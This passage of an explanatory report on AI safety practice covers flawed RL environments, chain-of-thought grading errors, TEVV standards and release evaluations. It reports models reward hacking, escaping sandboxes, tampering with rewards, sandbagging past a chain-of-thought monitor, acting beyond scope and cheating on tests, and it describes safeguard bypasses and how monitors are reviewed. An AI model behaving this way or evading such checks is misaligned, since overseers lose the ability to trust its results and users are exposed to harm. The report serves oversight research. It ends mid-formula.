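The new process also had gaps. Human reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so those flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The automated checks missed other flawed environments entirely. In response, Anthropic tightened the criteria for dismissing a flag and said it expected to work more closely with environment owners to make the checks more precise.

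### An invented example of the two leaks

Missed defects and wrongly dismissed flags need different fixes, so a developer with limited staff has to know which problem is larger. In an invented example, Heron's developer has 1,000 environments, 100 of them defective. The automated monitor flags 90 of the defective environments and misses 10. Human reviewers then wrongly dismiss 20% of the 90 correct flags, which lets another 18 defective environments through. In total, 28 defective environments remain in training, almost two-thirds of them because reviewers dismissed correct flags.

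If D is the number of defective environments, s the share that the monitor flags and d the share of those correct flags that reviewers dismiss, the number left in training is

D × (1 − s + s × d).

A better monitor that caught 95 of the 100 defects would leave 24 in place, because it would miss five and reviewers would still dismiss 19 correct flags. Keeping the old monitor and halving the wrongful dismissals would leave 19. Even a perfect monitor would leave 20 if the reviewers did not improve. With a monitor that catches 90% of defects, human review lets more defects through than the monitor does whenever reviewers dismiss more than about 11% of the correct flags.

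The monitor's false alarms also affect the reviewers. If it also flags 90 of the 900 sound environments, the reviewers see 180 flags, half of them mistaken, and may get used to dismissing them. A more precise monitor could therefore reduce wrongful dismissals even if it flagged no additional defects. This is a good reason for Anthropic to work on precision and the dismissal criteria together.

With these numbers, a second person could check the reviewers with little effort by rechecking a sample of dismissed flags. If the reviewers correctly dismiss all 90 false alarms, they dismiss 108 flags in total, and 18 of those, or one in six, concern a real defect. Rechecking 30 randomly chosen dismissals would therefore find about five defective environments on average. By comparison, only about one in 82 of the 820 environments that the monitor never flagged is defective. Anthropic published neither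 its detection rate nor its dismissal rate in this account, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether the monitor missed more defects than the reviewers wrongly dismissed.

### Grading the chain of thought by accident

OpenAI made a similar mistake with chains of thought. Graders saw the reasoning in some RL runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and two smaller models. GPT-5.5 was unaffected. OpenAI discovered this after building a system that automatically detects runs where this happened and applying it to past runs.

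OpenAI showed a draft of its findings to Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, before publishing them. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that Anthropic's error affected 8% of RL episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories (recorded attempts at a task).

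OpenAI had two main reasons to think the damage was small. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability score, a measure of how well their reasoning shows what they are doing, stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and again saw no effect on the monitorability score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

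Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed, and said this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the error would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about rare statements. If a model mentioned a power-seeking aim in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader marked it down only in those, that would be about 15 in every million trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Over a long training run, the model could learn to stop mentioning the aim while the rest of its reasoning, and therefore its monitorability score, stayed the same. The reviewer thought there was perhaps a 3% chance that the training had suppressed such aims or other concerning content.

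Both companies had a policy against this training and broke it without noticing. A written rule evidently needs an automatic check in the code that passes data to the grader, and someone responsible for that check. Redwood is less worried about these models than about a company repeating such errors with more dangerous ones. It also cautions against focusing only on this error, because training on outputs can change a model's reasoning even when no grader reads that reasoning.

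### What a model learns from hackable environments

To find out what might have happened without the repairs it made in spring, Anthropic deliberately trained an Opus-class model on 80 real RL environments that were hackable. Monitoring had shown a model hacking some of them during at least one real training run, and a quality review had found the rest to be hackable.

The resulting model pursued high scores strongly enough to take potentially harmful actions to get them. In simulations based partly on the Hugging Face incident, it tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, including some belonging to third parties. It would also tamper with its own reward function and give advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader. On one kind of task, it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat.

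Anthropic ran the same cybersecurity simulations on the version of the model from before the extra training and on several of its public models. None misbehaved as much as the model with the extra training. The earlier version is the more informative comparison because the public models differ from the trained one in many other ways. That comparison supports Anthropic's conclusion that substantial reward hacking in training can make a model willing to carry out long sequences of harmful actions to complete a task.

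The experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary training. Another language model simulated the result of every tool call, so the trained model never attacked a real system and may have behaved differently as a result. Its training also concentrated on environments known to be flawed, while a production run mixes flawed environments with many sound ones. Anthropic's August account does not describe a comparison with a copy trained on 80 sound environments, which would have helped separate the effect of the hacking from that of extra RL.

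Anthropic nevertheless suspects that its quality control prevented worse incidents, and that the faults it missed contributed to those that occurred. A later investigation only partly supports this. Anthropic looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, a tendency to explain away evidence against continuing a task, and found no single root cause. The behaviour appeared in some RL transcripts but did not become more common as training went on. This is evidence against the simple explanation that flawed environments taught the model biased reasoning. It is less informative about recklessness, the other problem Anthropic identified, which more closely resembles the 80-environment result.

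The same investigation found that adding more alignment environments to RL reduced biased reasoning on a test that Anthropic had kept out of training. This is encouraging, but *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* cautions that alignment training may change what a reward-seeking model believes about its graders without changing its values. Such a model could learn that graders reward aligned behaviour, then behave differently in a deployment with no obvious grader. A held-out test does not fully rule this out, because the model may recognise it as a test. This is one reason to audit alignment separately from training.

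### OpenAI's practices for frontier RL

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and put its largest planned run on hold. It published its own guidelines for RL training in late September. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, though OpenAI treats that as an aspiration for now.

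Many of the recommendations address the problems Anthropic had in the spring. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI wants AI agents to help clean up training datasets and developers to track how often a model recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI proposes "blocking thresholds" for this recognition, presumably levels at which a run may not continue. It also recommends storing the agents' transcripts in a form nobody can alter, such as write-once storage, which would give investigators a reliable record.

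Anthropic and OpenAI differ somewhat in how they treat a model that cheats. Anthropic's account of the spring focuses on removing or repairing the environment. OpenAI both cleans up the environment and penalises the model for exploiting it. Penalties work for hacks that the grader recognises, but any hack it misses still earns the full reward, so training may favour hacks that are harder to detect.

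Anthropic had to consider the same danger in the summer, when it paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. It had already built a classifier to block models' attempts to escape from tests during evaluations. Before using a similar classifier in training, Anthropic modified it to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. Most RL had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments stayed paused until someone could review them manually.

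OpenAI's recommendation on live alarms may be the most useful for preventing dismissed flags. The August rule, with its 30-minute limit, relied on staff to pause the run. The September guidelines recommend that a priority alert page the person on call and pause the affected run automatically. An unanswered alarm would then delay training, whereas a system that waits for a person may let the model keep learning from the fault. Anthropic's re-certification rule similarly keeps a repaired environment out until someone approves it. A reviewer could still approve something too readily under either arrangement.

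Anthropic's account describes repairs it had made and reports some results, while OpenAI's September guidelines are mostly about what developers should do. The guidelines cover only RL and leave out internal and external deployment. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. This suggests that OpenAI had adopted some of the September practices, but does not show how many.

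OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September after internal tests found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, and that it continued tasks without asking for permission. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI hoped to use the same base model for further RL runs. That would let the company keep the expensive pretraining and redo some of the later training. Because the tests found the problems when the model was nearly ready, OpenAI gave up a planned release. This was a much larger setback than Anthropic's in February, when staff spotted the fault during the run and lost three days of training.

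### Automated alignment researchers

Some of this work may soon need fewer people. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study in which Claude acted as an automated alignment researcher on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), privacy violations and reward hacking. For each failure, Claude searched the literature, proposed a method and data, trained a "student" model and tested the result, then tried again.

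Anthropic measured success as the share of the "safety gap" that Claude closed. The gap is the difference between the student model's original score and a perfect score on several public benchmarks. Anthropic rejected methods that damaged the student's general abilities and forbade Claude to copy its own alignment directly into the student. A monitoring agent read each proposed method before Claude could run it.

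Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on each of the ten failures. The best methods also worked on benchmarks that Claude had not seen during the research, and on Petri, an open-source tool that simulates adversarial conversations. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones Claude had used. For deception, at least, these larger models were still far from frontier scale, because Claude had started with Gemma-2-2B, a small model.

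Anthropic also asked 28 human safety researchers to devise methods, giving each up to eight hours. Six of them worked on deception, where their proposals closed 20% of the gap on average, compared with 85% for Claude. Claude had the advantage of being able to test and revise its ideas, and submitted more than 150 attempts in one run, while the researchers could not revise theirs. Claude's best method on deception was only 20% better than the best human proposal, so at least one person did far better than the human average. Anthropic does not treat the result as a direct comparison, and sees it more as evidence for letting Claude find promising methods that people then refine.

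In a further test using a production model, Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to correct an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best closed 65% of the gap with just over 2,000 training examples, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. If the result holds up, a small team could, in a few days, get most of the measured benefit of a much larger training effort.

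However, Anthropic did not test whether the measured improvement would survive the extensive RL on other tasks that a production model goes through. The ten failures were narrower than those that matter in production, and some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark. An accepted method may also have damaged an ability that nobody measured.

The automated researchers also cheated occasionally. Claude Opus 4.8 checked about 1,600 transcripts and found attempts to cheat in 39 of them, or 2.4%. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's attempts still tend to appear in its reasoning, which is another reason to protect the chain of thought during training. However, Anthropic relied on one of its own models to check the work, and that model may share the automated researchers' blind spots.

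The study supports using fewer people to devise and test fixes for failures that already have good benchmarks. People would still have to decide which failures matter, build new tests, keep some of them hidden from the automated researchers and judge whether a fix is safe to use. Anthropic's difficulties in the spring came from producing environments faster than it could review them. An automated researcher that makes 150 attempts at a single problem could add to the review backlog, so a developer that adopts one may need to move the freed staff into review.

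## Specifying the tests: testing, evaluation, verification and validation

Before checking whether a fix or safeguard "works", a developer has to decide what "works" means. A safeguard can score well in a test but depart from its design, or follow its design perfectly but fail to stop a real attacker. Standards writers use the four terms in TEVV to distinguish these meanings. Suppose Heron's developer adds a classifier that reads every request and draft reply, and blocks any that would help someone make a biological weapon.

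### The four words applied to one classifier

In its July 2025 outline of a TEVV standard, NIST uses "evaluation" as the general term. Testing is one of many evaluation methods, while verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals. The four terms are therefore not steps in a fixed order, and the same test can contribute to both verification and validation.

Testing means measuring a characteristic by a strictly specified, repeatable procedure. In an invented example, staff run the classifier on 1,000 requests that biologists have labelled dangerous and 10,000 they have labelled harmless, such as students' questions about vaccines. It blocks 960 of the dangerous requests and 50 of the harmless ones. Anyone who repeats the procedure should get nearly the same figures.

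An evaluator then compares the figures with a documented criterion. The classifier blocked 96% of dangerous requests and 0.5% of harmless ones, so it passes if the developer decided in advance that it must block at least 95% of the former and at most 1% of the latter. It would fail if the developer had required it to block 99% of dangerous requests. Evaluation does not always need a test, because NIST's definition also covers qualitative judgements. For example, biologists could read the policy behind the labels and judge whether it covers the most dangerous steps in making a weapon.

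Verification checks that the finished work meets the requirements its builders received. The specification for Heron's classifier would probably include the 95% criterion. It should also require the classifier to run on every route to the model: the chat app, the interface that other companies' software uses to call Heron, the coding tool and the services of any cloud partner. To verify this coverage, an engineer would send a known dangerous request along each route and check that the classifier blocked it. The score on labelled requests doesn't measure coverage, because the staff feed those requests straight to the classifier.

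Suppose the engineers forgot to run the classifier on one route, and a tenth of dangerous requests arrive that way. The classifier now blocks 96% of the other nine-tenths, or 86.4% of the total, although its test score has not changed. Even 86.4% overstates the protection, because anyone who discovers the open route can send every request through it. In one of the 2026 incidents, a classifier was not running on one route.

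Validation is a check that the product meets the requirements of its intended use. NIST notes that, unlike verification, it requires knowledge of the user and the setting. The developer wants the classifier to stop people who are trying to build a weapon, and such people will rephrase a request that fails. If the classifier has a 96% chance of blocking each new wording, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

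1 − 0.96^n.

With 20 attempts, this comes to about 56%. Real attempts are not independent, because the developer may suspend an account after a few refusals, and an attacker who finds a wording that works can reuse it. One answer may be of little use to someone who needs a hundred. For validation, the developer therefore needs skilled people to attack the classifier over days or weeks, and experts to judge whether the extracted answers would bring an attacker closer to a weapon.

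In spring 2026, investigators at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, tried something similar from outside, with tests involving an explosive device and the electrical grid. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), the tests triggered safeguards on Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, including refusals and account suspensions, but the investigators still got usable information from each in under 12 hours. GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable, though the investigators had also drawn on other sources and their own experience. It agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance. The results are good evidence that determined people could get past the safeguards, but they give little indication of how often such people would succeed or how much the platforms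 contributed.

### NIST's guidance and whether it binds anyone

The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that NIST published in 2023, calls for a testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) methodology. The framework has four parts, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, and TEVV belongs mainly to Measure. NIST has since tried to add detail in two other documents.

The July 2025 outline could become an international standard. NIST plans to turn it into a full draft and submit that to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in international work on AI standards. If the committee proposes the draft and the international subcommittee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, takes it up, NIST will have no more influence over the result than any other contributor. The TEVV document was still an outline a year later, when NIST updated its project page on 30 July 2026, while a companion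 document on describing models and datasets had reached a public draft.

The outline is most useful on the limits of TEVV. Formal verification, roughly a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, is not generally achievable for large models. Many results will be probabilities and may go out of date as the system or its surroundings change. The developer understands the model but may not know how resellers and their customers will use it, and those customers know their own needs but not the model. Heron's developer could therefore verify the classifier on its own routes and still need other companies' help to validate it in their products. NIST also warns that an organisation that defines security as a property of the model alone will miss the infrastructure around it. Heron's developer would make this mistake if it tested the classifier without checking the routes.

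On 7 August 2026 NIST released a draft, AI 200-2, that describes a method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. NIST announced the draft in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). The method has four stages: articulate and organise; define and construct; apply and measure; and synthesise and interrogate (Marks, 2026, *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*).

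Heron's developer would first state what it needs to know, such as whether the classifier stops a trained biologist with a month to spare. It would then decide what to measure and build the assessment from "events" and "tools", which produce data on "blocks" related to the concepts of interest. One event might be the run on labelled requests, and another a month of attacks by biologists. The staff would then interpret the results together and ask what decision they support.

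Marks, a consultant on risk and compliance, welcomes the absence of a standard list of tests. He points to the draft's use of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good one once people treat it as a target. If the developer retrains the classifier until it blocks 99% of the labelled requests, the score will rise even if attackers' wordings still get through. He wants managers to ask what the staff were trying to learn and what they did not test, instead of whether the system "passed TEVV". However, developers that set their own objectives can choose easy ones, and their results may not be comparable.

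Comments on AI 200-2 closed on 6 October, and NIST does not appear to have published a revision by late November. It has published related drafts, which use "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "AI" because an executive order directed agencies to change the term (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). On 9 November, NIST (2026) announced a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems and ways to mitigate them. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) followed on 24 November and is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Uplift is the extra ability a system gives its user. It matters for validation because blocking an answer achieves little if the user could have done as well without it.

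NIST had also joined the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, in publishing advice on incidents in training and evaluation on 16 October. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists validating monitors and verifying containment as separate practices, but the two terms still overlap. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should "validate" that monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work before they restart agents. Under the definitions in NIST's outline, confirming that a shutdown mechanism works as designed is closer to verification. Validating it would mean finding out whether it stops a capable agent in realistic conditions.

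None of these documents binds a developer. The risk framework and the October practices are voluntary, the outline is a proposal for a voluntary standard, and the others are draft guidance. Even a finished standard would bind only companies that adopted it or had to follow it under a contract or a law. In *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV*, Richards (2025) praised NIST's process on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce as a route to voluntary standards grounded in industry expertise. The White House's own framework for testing frontier models is also voluntary. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* relays an Axios report that the updated version would stay secret. If so, outsiders could not compare its criteria with NIST's.

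### Comments from the Frontier Model Forum and Hugging Face

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded, supported the outline but asked for separate guidance on general-purpose models, because nobody can list in advance everything that such a model might be able to do. It contrasted them with a classifier that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. The classifier makes mistakes, but people know what goes in, what comes out and what could go wrong, so they can write requirements for it. The Forum wanted the new guidance to draw on practices in its own technical reports, which include simulating a threat and testing whether a model helps with the steps where attackers usually get stuck.

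The Forum is right about models like Heron, because verification is only as good as the specification behind it. Its proposal would also make the leading companies' existing practices part of the standard for judging them. The argument is weaker for safeguards. Heron's classifier receives far more varied inputs than the X-ray system, but it can only block or allow, and its developer can specify where it must run.

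The Forum also asked NIST to distinguish more clearly between a model and the system around it, and to cover marginal risk, the risk a system adds to what people can already do with other tools. The distinction matters for Heron because the public uses it with the classifier but someone who stole a copy could run it without, so test results for one setup don't describe the other. To account for marginal risk, the developer can validate the protected model by comparing what people achieve with it to a baseline of what they achieve with textbooks and search engines. The Forum wants microbiologists, virologists and others with laboratory experience to take part in such assessments, because AI researchers alone may miss the parts of an answer that matter.

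Hugging Face objected to the outline's framing, arguing that TEVV is only one form of AI evaluation, alongside benchmarking, safety evaluation under attack, measurement of underlying abilities, open-ended exploration and studies of real-world impact. CISA's *AI Red Teaming* takes nearly the opposite position, placing red-teaming within AI TEVV, and AI TEVV within the TEVV that engineers have applied to software for more than four decades.

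This disagreement is partly about words. NIST's definition of evaluation is broad enough to include a benchmark or an impact study, as long as someone has documented the method and criteria. Exploratory red-teaming fits the definition less well, because a red-teamer who spends a week looking for unexpected behaviour in Heron may have no criterion to apply until they find some. Hugging Face is therefore right that a developer could complete every planned check and still miss a failure nobody had thought to specify. CISA's case is strongest for the software around the model, where engineers' usual methods still apply.

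Hugging Face's advice on test quality mainly concerned contamination, which occurs when test questions leak into a model's training data and inflate its score. It reported that roughly 3% of benchmark questions are available directly from public sources, and that performance dropped by 15% without this leakage. Heron's classifier would have the same problem if the developer trained and tested it on the same wordings from red-teamers, because the 96% would then partly measure memorisation. Hugging Face recommended regular checks for leaked questions, tests that change over time, and rules for retiring a benchmark once most systems score near the maximum.

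### What developers publish

Industry comments to NIST use TEVV as a name for a kind of work. TechNet (2025), a trade association, wrote that its members include many leading developers and that they use TEVV methods, and the Frontier Model Forum refers to TEVV practices. TEVV is harder to find as a team name. OpenAI and Anthropic have safety teams with names such as Preparedness and Safeguards, though a less visible team, or one at another company, might use TEVV. The table therefore matches the four terms to what the two companies' published work does, whatever the companies call it.

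| Word | Examples from OpenAI and Anthropic | What the examples leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Safety test results in system cards; Anthropic's 24 comparisons of automated and human attacks on its biological-weapons classifiers | Whether the tests resemble what real attackers do |
| Evaluation | Capability thresholds, and OpenAI's judgement that Astra had reached Critical for cybersecurity | How much discretion goes into applying a threshold |
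| Verification | Anthropic's check of RL environments against an agreed specification; OpenAI's automatic search for runs in which graders saw the chain of thought | Whether each safeguard runs on every route to a released model |
| Validation | OpenAI's comparison of models' behaviour in tests and in ordinary use | How often safeguards stop people who intend harm |

Testing is the best documented of the four. Developers publish results with new models, and scores are easy to report and compare. NIST has also drafted detailed guidance on one type of test, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, though it says consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge". Evaluation is reasonably well documented too, because developers publish their thresholds in advance. But OpenAI's Critical threshold describes an ability in words, so someone still has to judge whether a set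 of scores meets it.

Validation is harder to document because people who want to build a weapon do not take part in studies. Developers use substitutes such as bounty hunters, who try to get past a classifier but have no reason to build a weapon. A bounty hunter's success shows a weakness in the classifier, but not whether the answers would be enough for someone with a real plan, or whether that person would be as skilled at getting them.

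The published evidence is thinnest on verification, at least for safeguards on released models. Both examples in the table concern training, and both companies introduced the systematic check after faults had affected training runs. Checking whether a classifier runs on a given route is ordinary engineering, so the difficulty of formally verifying a large model does not explain the shortage of evidence. Developers may well run such checks routinely and consider them too dull to publish, or worry that a list of routes would help attackers. They could still publish the date of the latest check, who was responsible for it, and any gaps they had found and closed.

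## Running the safety evaluations for a release

Before Heron's release, its evaluators run capability evaluations, which measure what the model could help someone do without safeguards, and safeguard evaluations, which measure how well refusals, classifiers and access limits withstand attempts to get past them. They have to keep the two separate because a refusal, which counts as a success in a safeguard evaluation, would hide the model's abilities in a capability evaluation.

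### Choosing the threat and fixing the criterion

The evaluators first decide which harms to test for. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) prioritises risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. On that basis, it tracks three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Requiring a risk to be measurable is practical, but it can exclude a serious danger from the formal process because nobody has a good test for it yet.

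Developers also have to decide what kind of person they assume might misuse the model. For its High threshold in biology, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) assumes a novice who wants to make a known pathogen and mainly lacks laboratory skill, so the tests cover fixing experiments that have gone wrong. For the Critical threshold, it assumes an expert who wants to create something new, so the model has to predict how altered proteins and viruses will behave. Narrow threat models like these cover fewer routes to harm than a broader one would, but they make each score easier to interpret.

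The team should next write down the criterion, before anyone sees a result, because people who know the score can nearly always find a reason to change it. One option is to compare the model with human experts. OpenAI had 12 scientists with doctorates take a test on faulty laboratory procedures, and set its threshold at the 80th percentile of their scores, which was 36.4%. This bases the threshold on measured human performance, although 12 people are a small sample and answering questions is not the same as doing laboratory work. Where no human baseline exists, a developer can ask experts what score would worry them. OpenAI consulted 14 outside experts for its new Critical-level biology tests, and calls the resulting thresholds preliminary.

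The criterion also has to specify how the test results are combined. Astra exceeded the thresholds on three of the four High-level biology tests, and OpenAI treated it as High. If the rule had required exceeding all four, Astra would have been below High.

Developers also choose where the burden of proof lies. OpenAI describes its High rating in biology as precautionary and says that laboratory studies might later change it. Anthropic seems to have required more evidence before applying its higher biological threshold, CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 places the model below CB-2 partly because it still had several weaknesses that the company had judged to rule out CB-2 for an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. The precautionary approach will sometimes restrict a harmless model. Anthropic's approach avoids some of these unnecessary restrictions,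 but it depends on the weaknesses being real and on users being unable to work around them.

### Choosing the version to test

Testing an early checkpoint leaves time to act on the results, but later training may change the model, so most teams will need to test the final version too. The blogger Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic checked a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for refusals and deliberate underperformance. The sample covered two partly trained snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6, the final model, and a helpful-only version trained to comply with requests that the public model would refuse.

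The configuration can matter even more than the checkpoint. OpenAI gives vetted security researchers less restricted access, called Daybreak Blue. It found that Astra completed 2.4% of a set of tasks with its standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. The tasks involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit (working code that takes advantage of a software flaw). An evaluator who tested only the standard product would have wrongly concluded that Astra could hardly write exploits, because the safeguards caused the low score.

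Heron's team should use its least restricted version of the model for capability evaluations, and the exact configuration the public will get for safeguard evaluations. Developers also sell variants of the same model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Pro was GPT-5.5 with far more computing power per answer, and OpenAI tested it separately only where it thought the difference mattered. Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, thought this acceptable in most cases. It is less acceptable near a threshold, because the extra computing power may be enough for the model to cross it.

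### Drawing out the model's full ability

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. With a vague prompt or poor tools, Heron may fail a task it could do, and the evaluators would then understate the danger. OpenAI treats its capability scores as a lower bound, because further training, longer runs or better tools might improve performance.

Refusals are the easiest problem to see in the scores. On OpenAI's 60-question test of tacit laboratory knowledge, which people pick up by doing the work, Astra scored 63.33%, below the threshold of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal and deliberately incomplete answer as correct, the score rose to 90%. That means Astra gave 38 right answers, 16 refusals or deliberately incomplete answers, and six wrong answers. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra on biology, leaves refused questions out of its scores, a method that would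 give 38 out of 44 here, or about 86%.

OpenAI's adjustment yields an upper bound, and overestimating is safer than underestimating in a test for danger. SecureBio's gives a more natural estimate if the refused questions are about as hard as the rest, but they may well be harder. Either adjustment puts Astra over the threshold on this test, so it exceeds three of the four High-level thresholds instead of two.

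A helpful-only model removes most of this guesswork. However, a developer has to train it and guard it closely, and the extra training can change the model's abilities. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a human protein, Astra scored 0.40 and its helpful-only version scored 0.35, both below the threshold of 0.60. OpenAI reported the higher score, which is sensible when the aim is to find the limit of the model's abilities.

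Results also depend on how many attempts the model gets. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, has a set of ten long attack scenarios called CyScenarioBench. Astra solved nine of them at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. For cyber-attacks the first figure is often more relevant, because an attacker can see whether an exploit works and try again if it doesn't. Someone following laboratory advice may have no quick way to tell a good answer from a bad one, so the average is a better guide. The team should fix the number of attempts and the computing budget in advance, preferably by estimating what a real attacker could use.

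These evaluations assume that the model is trying to do well. To find out how well it could detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects. Accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the questions on which it had underperformed. The same monitor caught nearly all such questions for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so this is not evidence that it would sandbag unprompted. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably, so a low score from a model of this kind is less reassuring than it used to be.

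### Running the tests and reading the transcripts

The team has to choose between a realistic environment and a closed one. Internet access and the freedom to install software bring a cyber test closer to an attacker's working conditions, but they also give the model ways to look up answers or leave the test environment. OpenAI ran ExploitGym, the benchmark involved in the Hugging Face incident, in an updated version that stays offline and blocks new software packages. For its most demanding tests of Astra, OpenAI allowed web access and had experts watch the model. Close supervision makes the riskier setting defensible, but a team can supervise only a few tests this closely.

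After scoring, evaluators have to read the transcripts, because a score can be too high or too low. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to say which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. OpenAI's staff read the transcripts and found that some interim checkpoints had worked out the number from an environment variable whose name contained "single_true". OpenAI is retiring the test. Nobody would have found the fault from the scores alone, particularly as the Astra version that OpenAI reported on scored zero.

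Graders can be faulty as well. SEC-bench Pro tests a model's ability to find flaws in software that runs code in web browsers, but its public grader could not reliably determine whether the model had found the intended flaw. OpenAI added a second agent to audit each solution and reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainer.

Some shortcuts take a model outside its task. Before Astra's release, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, put it in simulations of difficult cyber evaluations in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. According to OpenAI, Astra went outside the intended scope and attacked simulated open-source projects in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in two of 500. Stating the limits clearly is therefore an easy way to improve almost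 any test, but it does not remove the problem. The test also then measures whether the model obeys a stated rule rather than whether it can judge what is off limits. AISI also could not tell how far Astra's suspicion that the setting was fake had affected its actions.

Unsolvable tasks increase the incentive to cheat and distort honest scores. OpenAI stopped using one test of AI research ability partly because some of its problems could not be solved under test conditions. If 15 tasks in 100 are impossible, the best honest score is 85%, so a model could not reach a danger threshold of 90% without cheating.

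An invented example shows how much the treatment of such cases can matter. Heron succeeds on 40 of 100 cyber tasks, and the developer requires stronger safeguards once the success rate reaches 35%. The transcripts show that Heron cheated on eight of the 40, and that 15 of the 100 tasks are unsolvable, including five of those eight. That leaves 85 sound tasks, of which Heron solved 32 honestly and passed three by cheating.

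If the team scores every cheat as a failure and keeps the broken tasks, Heron gets 32%, which is under the line. If it removes the broken tasks, the score is 32 out of 85, or about 38%. If it also counts the three remaining cheats as successes, because Heron might have solved those tasks honestly, the score is 35 out of 85, or about 41%. Scoring cheats as zero is fair in a competition between models, but it can hide an ability in a test for danger, so the team should publish both the 38% and 41% figures and rerun the three tasks after closing the loophole. Some cheats are also evidence of capability, since a model that breaks out of a sandbox to steal the answer may have failed the assigned task but shown considerable skill at hacking.

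Tests can also fail through saturation. Once most models score near the maximum, a test can no longer show how far one exceeds another or whether more computing power would help. OpenAI retired both of its old tests for High cyber capability for this reason, and is considering doing the same with two of the four High-level biology tests. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, complains that Anthropic's tests of autonomy were fully saturated and that the company was relying on impressions instead. A developer in that position can build harder tests, which takes months, or compare the new model with an older one that it understands better. Anthropic relied partly on such a comparison for Opus 5.5's biological rating. Comparison is quick, but any mistake in assessing the older model carries over to the new one.

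### What a clean result can support

Suppose Heron's evaluators give it 300 tasks that offer a chance to exceed its authority, and it never takes one. If its true failure rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

For large samples, 3 divided by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. If Heron does 100,000 similar tasks a day, a failure rate at the 1% bound would mean about 1,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but 300 clean attempts aren't enough to establish that. To rule out more than ten failures a day, a developer would need about 30,000 clean attempts.

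A small sample can easily miss a real problem. OpenAI used 54,218 past tasks from its employees to simulate how Astra would have behaved, and had a monitor label the results. The monitor flagged serious misaligned behaviour 34 times, a rate of 0.063%. At that rate, a random sample of 300 such tasks would have about an 83% chance of containing no flags, but 100,000 tasks a day would produce about 63 flags a day.

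The calculation depends on independence, which is often the weakest assumption. Evaluators commonly write a few scenarios and run each many times. If Heron's 300 attempts came from ten scenarios with 30 runs each, and the runs within a scenario always turned out alike, the team would really have only ten observations. The upper bound would then be about 26%. In less extreme cases, a standard approximation for the effective number of attempts is

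n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r),

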